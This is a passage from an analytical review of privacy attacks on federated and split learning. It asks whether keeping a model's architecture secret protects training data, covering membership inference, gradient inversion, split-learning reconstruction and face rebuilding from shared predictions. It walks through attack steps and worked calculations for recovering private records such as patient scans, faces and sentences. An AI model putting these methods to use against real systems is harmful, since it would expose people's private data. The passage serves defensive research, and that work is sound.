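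With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier attack. A version that needs less computation trains shadow models only without the suspect record and measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. It identified 7.1%.

The architecture matters only in the first step. Suppose that, for one patient's scan, shadow models that trained on the scan have an average score of 4 (a probability of 98.2%) and the others have an average of 2 (88.1%), both with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model scores 3.5. The ratio is

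e^(−(3.5 − 4)² / 2) / e^(−(3.5 − 2)² / 2) = e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125) = e ≈ 2.7

If half of all suspect records are members, this one is a member with a probability of 73%.

An attacker who guesses the wrong design might train shadow models that are more confident than the hospital's model would be. If both averages rise by 0.5, to 4.5 and 2.5, the score of 3.5 is exactly halfway between them, so the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing. If the wrong design instead lowers both averages by 0.5, the ratio is about 7.4 and the attacker is much too sure.

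The same error lowers the detection rate when the attacker needs a strict false-positive rate. For a rate of 0.1%, the attacker should call this scan a member if its score is above 2 + 3.09 = 5.09, which would catch 14% of models that had trained on it. With the wrong shadow models, the attacker would set the cutoff at 5.59 and catch only 6%.

If a wrong design shifted the averages equally for every record, the attacker could detect the shift by querying records that certainly weren't in the training data, and correct for it. Errors that vary from record to record are harder to correct. For example, blurry scans might be difficult for the attacker's design but easy for the hospital's model. Such mismatches are probably much less common between two networks from the same family than between a network and a decision tree.

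### Guessing a similar network

Carlini and colleagues ran two experiments on how wrong guesses about the target's architecture affect the attack. In the first, they trained six networks on CIFAR-10: three plain convolutional networks with 16, 32 or 64 filters, and three Wide ResNets of different widths. They attacked these networks with LiRA, using 64 shadow models of various designs. LiRA worked best when the shadow models had the same architecture as the target, but using a Wide ResNet of a slightly different width made very little difference.

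They also tried wrong guesses about the rest of the training procedure. Guessing the wrong optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) made little difference. It mattered most to guess the data augmentation correctly, meaning whether the owner had also trained on flipped, shifted or partly blanked-out copies of each image. A client that wants to make shadow models less accurate might therefore gain more from hiding how it prepares its data than from hiding its layers.

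In the second experiment, they attacked published CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained. Against a ResNet-34, LiRA identified 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the shadow models were also ResNet-34s, and 4% when they were either ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s. The target had 50,000 training images, so those rates correspond to roughly 2,500 and 2,000 images. Hiding the exact design from an attacker who guessed the right family would have protected about 500 images and left about 2,000 exposed.

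LiRA can become significantly weaker when the shadow models come from a different architecture family than the target. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) found this in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, where they ran the attack with three plain convolutional networks and four Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mismatches within a family generally did little harm. They also report that the attack works well when the shadow models are at least as complex as the target and gets much worse when they are simpler, so an attacker who is unsure should probably guess a bigger network. But they used only four shadow models per attack, and Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64, so the size of these losses might be different in an attack with more shadow models.

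### Less similar networks

Two later attacks work better against models with unfamiliar architectures. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, in which the attacker trains a copy to imitate the target's outputs and saves it after every pass through the data. The saved copies' losses on the suspect record give a rough history of how the target learned it. The attacker does the same with a shadow model, whose members are known, and trains a classifier to tell members' histories from non-members'.

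On CINIC-10, which extends CIFAR-10 to 270,000 images, this attack identified 5.3% of the members of a ResNet-56 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.0% for LiRA with 256 shadow models. Liu and colleagues then varied the architectures, using ResNet-56, WideResNet-32, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2. A wrong design from a related family, such as WideResNet-32 in place of ResNet-56, worked about as well as the right one. With unrelated designs, the attack did worse but still beat five other attacks that used the right design, the best of which identified only 0.6% of the ResNet-56's members.

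Liu and colleagues suggest that this robustness arises because the attacker makes both copies, one of the target and one of the shadow model. The copies can therefore share an architecture even if the target's is unknown, which keeps their histories fairly comparable.

*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents the second attack, RAPID. It uses both the target model's loss on a record and how far that loss is below the average loss of a few reference models that weren't trained on the record. A very high loss is good evidence that a record is not a member, and attacks that use only the difference can miss this. With four reference models and one shadow model, RAPID identified 5.1% of the members of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.2% for the version of LiRA that takes less compute.

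He and colleagues also tested RAPID on CINIC-10 with the wrong architecture. Among VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the wrong choice reduced the attack's performance only a little, even though these designs connect their layers differently. MobileNetV2 was the exception. He and colleagues think this may be because its layers widen and then narrow, but say the effect needs a clearer explanation. It is therefore hard to tell in advance which architectures are different enough for secrecy to help.

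### Guessing the wrong kind of model

Truex and colleagues compared models that differ much more from one another: decision trees, k-nearest neighbours (which labels a record from the most similar training records), logistic regression and naive Bayes. They tried every combination of these for the target, the shadow models and the final classifier that decides whether a record is a member. The table gives the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10, as a range because it also depends on the final classifier. Guessing would score 50%.

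| Target | Decision-tree shadow models | k-nearest-neighbour shadow models | Logistic-regression shadow models | Naive Bayes shadow models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 90.0–90.4% | 81.6–90.1% | 60.5–90.5% | 61.1–67.0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 50.3–55.3% | 68.3–69.9% | 55.0–65.3% | 50.9–55.6% |
| Logistic regression | 50.0–53.8% | 59.6–64.3% | 61.1–67.6% | 50.0–54.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 50.1–50.6% | 50.4–50.6% | 50.0–50.6% | 50.0–50.3% |

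On five of their seven datasets, the most accurate combination used a different type from the target's, so they conclude that matching the target's type may not help. But that combination beat using the target's type throughout by at most 0.16 percentage points, and they picked it from 64 combinations after seeing the results, so the difference could easily be chance.

Knowing the target's model type did help against some targets. When the target was k-nearest neighbours or logistic regression, shadow models of the same type gave the best result with every final classifier. Against logistic regression, an attack using decision-tree shadow models was little better than guessing. Against a decision tree, logistic-regression shadow models could do as well as decision-tree ones, but only with the right final classifier. With the wrong one, accuracy fell to 60.5%, and an attacker who didn't know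 the target's type might not know which to choose.

These results support keeping the architecture secret more than the paper's conclusion suggests, but only if the client could plausibly be using any of several very different kinds of model. An attacker would normally guess that an image model is a convolutional network or something similar.

Truex and colleagues also tested an attack from inside a collaboration. Three parties each trained a decision tree on their own data and could see each other's class probabilities for a record, but not each other's parameters. One party tried to work out which of the other two had trained on the record. On US census data it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack worked better when the two parties' data differed more, which is when parties have most to gain from collaborating. Since every party used a decision tree, the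 test doesn't show whether hiding the type of model would have weakened the attack.

### Covering several guesses at once

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) first assumed that the attacker knew the target was a neural network but didn't know its settings. The target sorted shoppers into 100 groups by their purchases. When the shadow model used the target's settings, the attack had 89% precision (the share of records it called members that were members) and 86% recall (the share of all members it found). Halving the shadow model's hidden units, batch size and regularisation (which discourages memorising) reduced these figures to 86% and 83%, and doubling the settings reduced them to 82% and 80%. An attacker who doesn't know the model's type either can try several types.

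They then assumed that the attacker didn't know the type of model. Using a single wrong type, such as a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) against a neural network, gave poor results. So they trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same data, and used the outputs of all three to train the final classifier.

| Target | Precision and recall, known type | Precision and recall, combined guesses |
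| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 86%, 86% | 88%, 85% |
| Logistic regression | 90%, 88% | 90%, 88% |
| Random forest | 100%, 100% | 94%, 93% |

Combining the guesses recovered nearly everything the attacker had lost by not knowing the target model's type. But each target's type was on the attacker's list, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it's missing. A company with an entirely new kind of model might still benefit from keeping it secret, although a new kind of layer in an otherwise ordinary network may not be different enough to help.

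These attacks would also produce many false positives. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a precision of 88% and a recall of 85% mean that the attack wrongly labels about 12% of non-members as members, over 100 times the rate in the LiRA tests. Combining guesses might be less effective at a stricter threshold.

### Attacks that ignore the architecture

Some attacks don't use shadow models. Salem and colleagues tested one that classifies a record as a member if the target's highest class probability is above a threshold, which the attacker sets by querying the target with random inputs. It performed only slightly worse than their other attacks, but it closely resembles the simple loss attack that identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attack like this can work without knowledge of the architecture and still be of little use for identifying members with confidence.

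The quantile-regression attack by Bertran and colleagues is much stronger. The attacker queries the target with many records the target wasn't trained on, then uses the scores to train one model that predicts a threshold for any record. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the score that only one in a thousand non-members like that record would exceed. If the target's score for the suspect record is above the threshold, the attacker calls the record a member. The attacker's model can have any architecture because it only has to predict the target's scores. Bertran and colleagues used the same architecture against every image classifier.

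They report precision, from which the share of members identified can be calculated if members and non-members are equal in number. The table gives that share for ResNet-50 targets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Quantile regression, architecture unknown | LiRA with eight shadow models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | About 28% | About 8% |
| CIFAR-100 | About 0.6% | About 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | About 0.2% | About 1.5% |

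On ImageNet, an attacker who used quantile regression and knew nothing about the architecture did better than one who ran LiRA in the usual way, with shadow models like the target. LiRA might have done better with more shadow models, but Bertran and colleagues lacked the resources to train the 64 that Carlini and colleagues had used. Quantile regression was much weaker on the smaller datasets, possibly because it had only 25,000 images to learn from. An attacker with little data may therefore still need shadow models, and so benefit from knowing the architecture.

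The experiments that used the wrong architecture date from 2018 to 2024 and mostly attack small image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues could train one CIFAR model in six minutes, so training hundreds was practical. Bertran and colleagues point out that training dozens of shadow models to attack a large commercial model would be too expensive. An attacker who can't afford even one good imitation gains little from learning the exact design, at least for this kind of attack.

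### Loss or parameters

Sablayrolles and colleagues argue that an ideal attacker needs only the target's loss, while Suri, Zhang and Evans argue that the attacker also needs its parameters. Sablayrolles and colleagues treat training as a random process that produces parameters θ with probability proportional to e^(−total training loss), so parameters that fit the data better are more likely.

Adding a record to the training data then multiplies the probability of θ by e^(−ℓ(θ)), where ℓ(θ) is the model's loss on that record. To make the probabilities add up to 1 again, one divides by the average of e^(−ℓ(φ)) over all the models φ that training could have produced without the record. The likelihood ratio is therefore

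e^(−ℓ(θ)) / average of e^(−ℓ(φ))

The target model's parameters affect this ratio only through the model's loss on the record, so an attacker who can calculate that loss from the model's output gains nothing more by seeing the parameters.

Even if Sablayrolles and colleagues are right, hiding the architecture could hinder an attacker who has the target's loss, because the lower half of the ratio depends on which models training could have produced, and this depends on the architecture. Suppose the target's loss on a record is 0.1, and models of the same design that haven't trained on the record all have a loss of 1.0. The ratio is e^0.9, or about 2.5, which makes membership 71% likely if it was 50% likely beforehand. If the attacker uses the wrong design and gets a loss of 0.4 from the comparison models, the ratio is only e^0.3, or about 1.35, and membership seems 57% likely.

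*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) extends this theory to graph neural networks, which make predictions about records that are linked to each other. In a network of patients and their relatives, for example, adding one patient can change the predictions for the whole family. The best attack must then also consider how including the patient changes the loss on nearby records, which the attacker can still do from outputs alone. Lassila and colleagues treat the architecture as extra information that the attacker may or may not have. They write that the attacker would ideally train the shadow models in a similar way to the target, but that how similar the training can be depends on this information.

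Suri, Zhang and Evans argue that the parameters do matter, because stochastic gradient descent doesn't fit the assumptions behind the loss-only result. Their argument strengthens the case for hiding parameters, but gives much less support for hiding the architecture alone.

### Smaller models can look like better secrets

A client that designs its own model may choose a smaller one than the group would have used. *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration* notes that more complex models tend to be more vulnerable to membership inference. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, this held for both the plain convolutional and Wide ResNet families.

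Suppose a hospital leaves a federation that uses a large shared network. It trains a small network instead and keeps the design secret, and a membership inference attack then identifies fewer of the patients in its training data. The hospital might credit secrecy for the drop, even if the smaller size caused all of it. To separate the two effects, it could give an attacker the small network's design, keep the parameters hidden, and run the attack again. If the attack does no better, the hospital could have published the design without losing protection against this attack.

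Truex and colleagues found that the choice of target model can greatly affect the accuracy of membership inference, even when the attacker knows the model type. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the target's type and used that type throughout was 90.4% accurate against a decision tree but 50.0% accurate against naive Bayes. They explain that a decision tree can grow a new branch for a single unusual record, while one record barely changes the averages that naive Bayes relies on.

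Conversely, secrecy could wrongly seem useless if a client chooses a larger private model, because the extra leakage from the larger model could cancel out the benefit of hiding its architecture.

A model's size alone doesn't reliably predict how much it leaks. Carlini and colleagues found that some models were 100 times as vulnerable as others with the same gap between training and test accuracy, a common measure of overfitting. He and colleagues even found that the larger of two versions of BERT, a language model, leaked less when both were fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, RAPID identified 1.1% of the members for the version with 110 million parameters, but only 0.2% for the one with 340 million. They suggest that the larger model had learned enough from its earlier training to do well on new examples without memorising as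 many of the fine-tuning ones. A hospital fine-tuning such a model would need to measure the leakage at each size, because the smaller version might expose more of its patients.

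## Whether rebuilding data from gradients and activations needs the architecture

To rebuild training images from a client's gradients, an attacker usually has to run the client's network, so hiding the architecture looks more useful here than against membership inference. But for some layers, the attacker can recover the input just by dividing one gradient by another, and the most successful attacks on split learning use a substitute network with a different architecture from the client's.

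### Matching gradients

Suppose a hospital computes a gradient g* from one X-ray and sends it to the server. The attacker looks for an image x that would have produced the same gradient, by minimising

d(g(x), g*) + α · R(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient that the hospital's model would produce on x, and d measures how far it is from g*. R(x) is a penalty that is large for noisy images, and α sets its weight. The attacker adjusts the pixels thousands of times to reduce the total.

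Early attacks used the squared difference between the two gradients as d. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, used the angle between them instead:

d = 1 − (g(x) · g*) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g*‖)

The cosine distance between two gradients is 0 when they point in the same direction. A trained network produces small gradients, but their direction carries a lot of information about the image. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from the gradients of a trained ResNet-152, one image at a time. They also recovered several images from a gradient that a client had averaged over 100 images.

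The attacker can't compute g(x), the gradient for an input x, without knowing how the network turns an input into a loss. Suppose a model has a single parameter w = 1, its loss is half the square of the prediction, and the client sends a gradient of 16. If the prediction is w · x, the gradient is w · x², so a positive input must be 4. If the prediction is w · x², the gradient is w · x⁴, so a positive input must be 2. An attacker who assumes the wrong formula can therefore match the gradient exactly but recover the wrong input. With millions of parameters, a wrong design would rarely match so well, so the attacker might at least notice the mistake from a poor match.

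The attacker needs more than the architecture. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer using their mean and variance over the current batch. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the attack by Geiping and colleagues assumed the attacker knew these statistics and the labels. When the attacker had to estimate the statistics, the reconstructions of a batch of 16 small images lost some detail, and the reconstruction of a single large photograph was unrecognisable.

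*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) shows that a server can sometimes calculate the statistics exactly. Clients often return a running mean, which is typically 90% of the server's previous value plus 10% of the new batch's mean. If the server sent out 2.0 and gets back 2.3, the batch mean was (2.3 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 5. The calculation is exact only if the client took a single training step.

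### Dividing one gradient by another

An attacker can recover the input to a dense (fully connected) layer without a search, by dividing the gradient for a unit's weights by the gradient for its bias. Fowl and colleagues used this kind of layer in their attack.

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.7) and the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's weighted sum is 0.5. The client sends gradients of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the unit's weights and 0.5 for its bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7, which is the input. If the client instead sends its updated parameters after one step, each parameter has changed by its gradient times the same step size, which cancels in the division.

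The attacker only has to know where the layer's numbers are in the message. In the digit network of McMahan and colleagues, the first layer has 784 × 200 weights and 200 biases. If the message lists the weights unit by unit and then the biases, the first unit's weights are at positions 1 to 784 and its bias is at position 156,801. The attacker doesn't need to know the rest of the network, including how many layers follow, or which loss the client uses.

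Geiping and colleagues prove that this works for any network that starts with dense layers, provided at least one of them has biases and the gradient isn't zero at any of them. Models for tabular data, such as patient records, often start this way. Most image classifiers have their dense layer at the end, so division recovers only the features that the earlier layers extracted from the image. Reconstructing the image from those features is much harder and normally requires knowing the earlier layers. Hiding the architecture therefore probably protects images better than tabular data.

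Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning on tabular data to predict which heart-failure patients would need to return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose patient information in the model weights, and the project did not continue.

Batching makes division less reliable. Suppose the client adds a second record, (0.8, 0.1), with δ = 0.25. The weight gradients become 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and 0.35 + 0.025 = 0.375, and the bias gradient becomes 0.75. Division now gives (0.4, 0.5), a weighted average of the two records that matches neither. If only one record in the batch activates a unit, dividing that unit's gradients still recovers the record exactly. Attackers use malicious architectures to exploit this.

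### Sending bare arrays of numbers

*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) suggests hiding the architecture from the server. Clients would send the server plain arrays of numbers to average, with no description of the network they belong to. The server would still receive the value of every parameter, so this proposal, unlike most, hides only the architecture.

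They concede that the sizes of the arrays could reveal a common architecture, but expect it to be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to work out the exact one, especially for the customised networks often used in healthcare.

They didn't test whether reconstruction needs the architecture, since their attacker always knew that the network was a ResNet-18. Geiping, Huang, Valadi and their colleagues also gave their attackers the design, so none of these experiments shows how much protection sharing arrays without the design would provide.

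Hiding the architecture may give some protection because many design choices have no parameters and don't affect the size of an array, such as the activation function, the connections that skip layers, and how a convolution treats the edges of an image. Geiping and colleagues found that the usual practice of padding the edges with zeros helps the attacker locate objects. But designers mostly choose from a few standard options, so an attacker could try the likely combinations and keep the one whose gradients match best. If the network starts with a dense layer, the attacker would only need to find the right part of the array to rebuild the data.

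Many people would still know the design. Every client needs it to train, and so does whoever writes the training program, which the server supplies in the standard method. To keep the design from the server, the clients would have to agree on a network among themselves and distribute the code some other way, and any client could still reveal the design to the server.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker has the architecture but not the parameters. They simulated clients that trained a ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, including one "high-risk" client with a single image. In their example from that client, the attack produced a recognisable X-ray when the attacker had the current parameters and accounted for batch normalisation, but failed without the current parameters. In their experience, hiding only the most important layers' parameters can be enough to prevent the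 attack.

The reconstructions were scored by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The attack started from an average chest X-ray taken from public data, which already scored 0.37 against the client's image, so a reconstruction that scores no higher reveals nothing useful. By this test, only the high-risk client leaked its data. The other clients had between 8 and 512 images each, and their reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the average X-ray was. Larger batches and more local training both made the attack harder.

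Hatamizadeh and colleagues also recommend that clients not share their batch-normalisation statistics. That may not be enough against newer attacks. On one version of ResNet-18, Valadi and colleagues estimated the statistics from other images and got slightly better reconstructions than an older method that used the client's running statistics.

### Which designs leak most

Some networks leak far more than others even when the attacker knows everything about them. *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared convolutional networks with transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image. The table shows how closely the same gradient-matching attack reproduced CIFAR-10 images.

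| Network | Type | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.09 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.08 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with features borrowed from transformers | 0.97 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 0.99 |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 0.99 |

ConvNeXt-T has no attention, so attention can't be the only cause. To find the others, Zhang and colleagues turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T in 14 steps and attacked the network after each one. Activation functions such as ReLU discard information, and removing most of them increased leakage the most, raising the SSIM from 0.17 to 0.96. Leakage also increased when the first layer was changed to cut the image into patches, and when batch normalisation was replaced with layer normalisation, which rescales each image separately.

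Transformers were also more vulnerable to membership inference, but the difference was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 3.7% of Swin-T's training images and 3.2% of ResNet-50's.

Making a network bigger doesn't necessarily protect the data. Geiping and colleagues found that deep networks were as vulnerable as shallow ones. The attack was less consistent on wider networks, but after several attempts it produced better images than on narrow ones.

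Valadi and colleagues tested more recent networks and found much less leakage. They gave the attacker the architecture, the parameters and the labels, and in most tests the client trained on only one image.

| Network | Conditions | Recognisable image? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution | CIFAR-10, batches of 16 | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution | CIFAR-10, batches of 16 | No |
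| The same | Fixed normalisation statistics | Yes |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, one image | Partly |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, two images | No |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, one image | No |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T | Adapted to CIFAR-10, one image | Yes |
| ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | Adapted to CIFAR-10, one image | No |

The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same depth and width and differ mainly in the order of operations, so an attacker could learn very little from the array sizes about which version a client uses. This supports one point made by Hatamizadeh and colleagues.

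The two studies agree about Swin-T on small images but disagree about ConvNeXt-T, probably partly because they adapted it differently. Zhang and colleagues tested a version whose first layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches, while Valadi and colleagues replaced that layer with one that keeps the full resolution. A network's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much it leaks.

A failed attack might only mean that the search got stuck. To check for this, Valadi and colleagues moved gradually from random noise to the true image, and at each point compared the next step with ten random steps of the same length. In 97% of these comparisons on YOLOv8-nano, a network that locates objects in photographs, at least one random step reduced the mismatch more than the step towards the true image, so a search would have had almost nothing to guide it. The attack also failed on the two other object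 detectors they tested, which gave similar results. But it failed on ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 with CIFAR-10 even though the step towards the true image was nearly always the best, perhaps because many different images produce similar gradients.

Valadi and colleagues used only one target image per setting and excluded attacks trained on similar data to learn what the images should look like. They also warn that many medical-imaging systems use small networks and low resolution, much like the networks that leaked in their tests.

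### Choosing a resistant design

The attackers in both studies knew the architecture, so the networks that resisted did not depend on keeping it secret. A hospital that trains the more resistant ResNet-18 could publish its design and keep the protection shown in these tests. Choosing a more resistant design may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the 14-step experiment, keeping the activation functions that Zhang and colleagues removed would have lowered accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points.

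By contrast, a hospital that trains a Swin-T on small images and keeps the architecture secret is relying on attackers not guessing a well-known design. Neither study measured how much protection that secrecy would give. The right test would be to attack the same update twice with the same parameters, once using the correct network and once using a plausible wrong one.

Protocols that let clients keep their architectures private often stop gradient inversion by means other than hiding the architecture. In FedMD, a client never sends its model's gradients, so the server has none to match even if it knows the architecture, though some attacks rebuild images from the logits. In ProxyFL, the proxy's architecture is public, and noise added during training protects what clients send.

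### One client recovering another's text

A client in ordinary federated learning has the model's architecture and parameters but sees only the combined update. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this information can be enough to recover other clients' sentences word for word.

The attacker first subtracts its own contribution. If five clients have an average gradient of 0.30 for some weight and the attacker's own gradient was 0.50, the other four averaged (5 × 0.30 − 0.50) / 4 = 0.25. The attack then repeats four steps:

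1. The attacker finds which tokens (words or parts of words) the other clients used. In many language models, a token's input vector gets a gradient only if the token appeared in the training text.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the gradients and by what the language model considers fluent.
3. It computes the gradient of each candidate and accepts those that are present in the combined gradient at a consistent strength.
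4. It subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find.

In one test, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens from film reviews. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly, with no false ones. It found 51 in the first pass and the other 49 after subtracting sentences it had already recovered. Three earlier attacks recovered no complete sentences in any test. The new attack stops working when the update combines too much text, and it made mistakes on longer passages.

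The attack works best on "parallel-residual" language models, such as Pythia and GPT-J. Each block of a language model has an attention part, which uses the surrounding text, and a dense part, which processes one position at a time. In most models the dense part receives the attention part's output, but in a parallel-residual model both parts receive the block's input. The dense part of the first block therefore receives only the token itself, so its activations for "fever" are the same in every sentence and the attacker can calculate them in advance.

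An attacker who knows the possible inputs can undo much of the blending caused by batches. In the dense-layer example, the two records gave combined weight gradients of (0.30, 0.375). An attacker who knew the inputs were (0.2, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.1) could work out that the first had δ = 0.5 and the second had δ = 0.25. Shrikanth and colleagues do the same for each distinct token, then use the results to check candidate sentences.

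They also tried a reduced version of the attack on GPT-2, which isn't parallel-residual. Out of 2,208 sentences across 12 tests, it accepted 57, of which 38 were exact. On the larger Mistral-7B it recovered 7 of 32. GPT-2 also uses the same vectors for input and output, which makes step 1 harder, so the block design may not explain the whole difference.

Clients can't hide the architecture from each other here, because each trains the full model. They could choose a different type of model, but an attack designed for that type might recover more. Adding random noise to the gradients reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tried, but limiting the size of the gradients made no difference.

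### UnSplit: a server that knows the client's layers

In split learning, the server receives the outputs of the client's layers, but not the layers' parameters or gradients. In *UnSplit*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) assume that the server knows the architecture of those layers and nothing else about them. They consider this realistic because the server's operator, such as a researcher working with several hospitals, may have designed the whole network.

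The server copies the client's layer structure, gives the copy random parameters, and starts with a guessed image. It adjusts the image to bring the copy's output closer to the output the client sent, then keeps the image fixed and adjusts the copy's parameters. It alternates between these two steps until the image and parameters stop improving. The server follows the protocol throughout, so the client can't detect the attack.

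The attack works best when the client runs only a few layers. With handwritten digits, the mean squared error of the recovered images was 0.048 when the client ran one layer and 0.098 when it ran six. The server also ends up with a working copy of the client's layers. When the client ran one layer, this copy combined with the server's own layers classified 97.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% for the original model. When the client ran six, the figure fell to 63.3%.

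Erdoğan and colleagues didn't repeat the attack with the wrong architecture. Their results show that the attack can work when the server knows nothing about the client's layers except their architecture, but they don't show whether the server needs to know the architecture.

### FORA and pseudo-clients: attacks without the client's design

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) presents the feature-oriented reconstruction attack (FORA), in which the server knows neither the client's architecture nor its parameters. It needs public images similar to the client's:

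1. During training, the server builds a substitute for the client's layers, with outputs of the same size as those the client sends.
2. It trains the substitute on the public images until its outputs are statistically hard to distinguish from the client's.
3. It trains another network to turn the substitute's outputs back into the public images.
4. It runs that network on the client's real outputs to recover the private images.

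The paper compares FORA with UnSplit and PCAT. In PCAT, a pseudo-client attack, the server also trains a stand-in for the client, but uses its own part of the network to guide the training. The server needs to know the task and have some of the client's private data, but it doesn't need to know the client's design. The table gives the SSIM of images recovered from CIFAR-10. FORA had 5,000 public images, and PCAT had 5% of the private data.

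| Where the client's part ends | UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Layer 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Layer 4 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

UnSplit, the only one of the three attacks that depends on knowing the architecture, did worst at the first three cuts. This shows that a server with suitable example images can do well without knowing the architecture. The architecture may still help an attacker, because UnSplit's worse results could be due to its different method or its lack of example images.

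FORA provides a more direct test. It built the substitute from three kinds of network block (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and got similar reconstructions with all of them. For CIFAR-10, the real client used a MobileNet, so none of the three matched. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the client used a ResNet-18, so the ResNet blocks came from the right family, but they gave no clear advantage. The test used only one cut, after layer 2, and FORA doesn't report results for a substitute with exactly the client's design.

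The choice of public images mattered much more. The SSIM on CelebA was 0.48 when the server used faces from a different collection and 0.78 when it used faces from CelebA's own test set. On CIFAR-10, the attack still worked reasonably well when the public images included no animals or no vehicles.

A client can protect itself better by running more layers or adding noise to their outputs than by hiding its design. On CIFAR-10, running four layers instead of two reduced the SSIM of FORA's reconstructions from 0.83 to 0.03. Keeping two layers but adding the strongest noise tested reduced it to 0.39, and the model's accuracy dropped only from 71.3% to 70.6%.

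## What leaks when clients share only predictions

When clients share only predictions, as in FedMD, the server receives only each client's scores on public data. It doesn't receive their architectures or parameters, and it has no gradients to invert. *Federated Distillation on Edge Devices* (2025) describes exchanging logits as leaking significantly less than sharing parameters. But what a model learned from its client's private data also affects its scores on public data, and researchers have used those scores to reconstruct faces and identify training records.

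### Rebuilding a face from two predictions

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, present an attack called paired-logits inversion. Suppose a client has trained a face-recognition model on private photographs of Ann, and the server wants to know what she looks like. The public dataset contains unmasked photographs of other people and masked photographs of everyone, including Ann. The attack then works like this:

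1. The server trains its own face-recognition model on the public data.
2. For each unmasked public photograph, it pairs its own model's prediction with the client's. It trains an inversion network to turn each pair back into the photograph.
3. It works out what pair of predictions Ann's unmasked face would produce.
4. It feeds this pair to the inversion network, which outputs a face.

The server can do the third step without the client's prediction on any private photograph. The client's model should be confident about Ann's unmasked face because it trained on it, while the server's model should be unsure because it has seen her only in a mask. The server therefore looks for the pair of predictions that maximises

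p_client(Ann) + p_server(Ann) + α · H(p_server)

H is the entropy, which is largest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all J people. The solution gives Ann a probability of 1 in the client's prediction and e^(1/α) / (J − 1 + e^(1/α)) in the server's. With α = 5 and J = 1,000, the server's prediction is almost uniform, giving Ann 0.122% and each other person 0.100%.

With several clients, the server builds a face from each client's predictions. It keeps the face that differs most from the others without being too noisy, since only a client with photographs of Ann should produce a distinctive face. This could also reveal which client has her photographs.

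### How well the faces matched

Takahashi and colleagues tested the attack on FedMD and two similar protocols, DS-FL and FedGEMS. DS-FL uses public data without labels, and in FedGEMS the server trains a larger model of its own and sends that model's predictions to the clients. Each test used private photographs of 200 people. A rebuilt face counted as a success if it was closer, by structural similarity (SSIM), to the average of the target's private photographs than to the average for any of the other 199 people or any average of public photographs. A face unrelated to the target would succeed at most 0.5% of the time, because it can be closest to only one of the 200.

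The table gives the success rates with ten clients. The last column is for a gradient-inversion attack on ordinary federated averaging.

| Dataset | Private photographs | Public photographs of the same people | FedMD | DS-FL | FedGEMS | Gradient inversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
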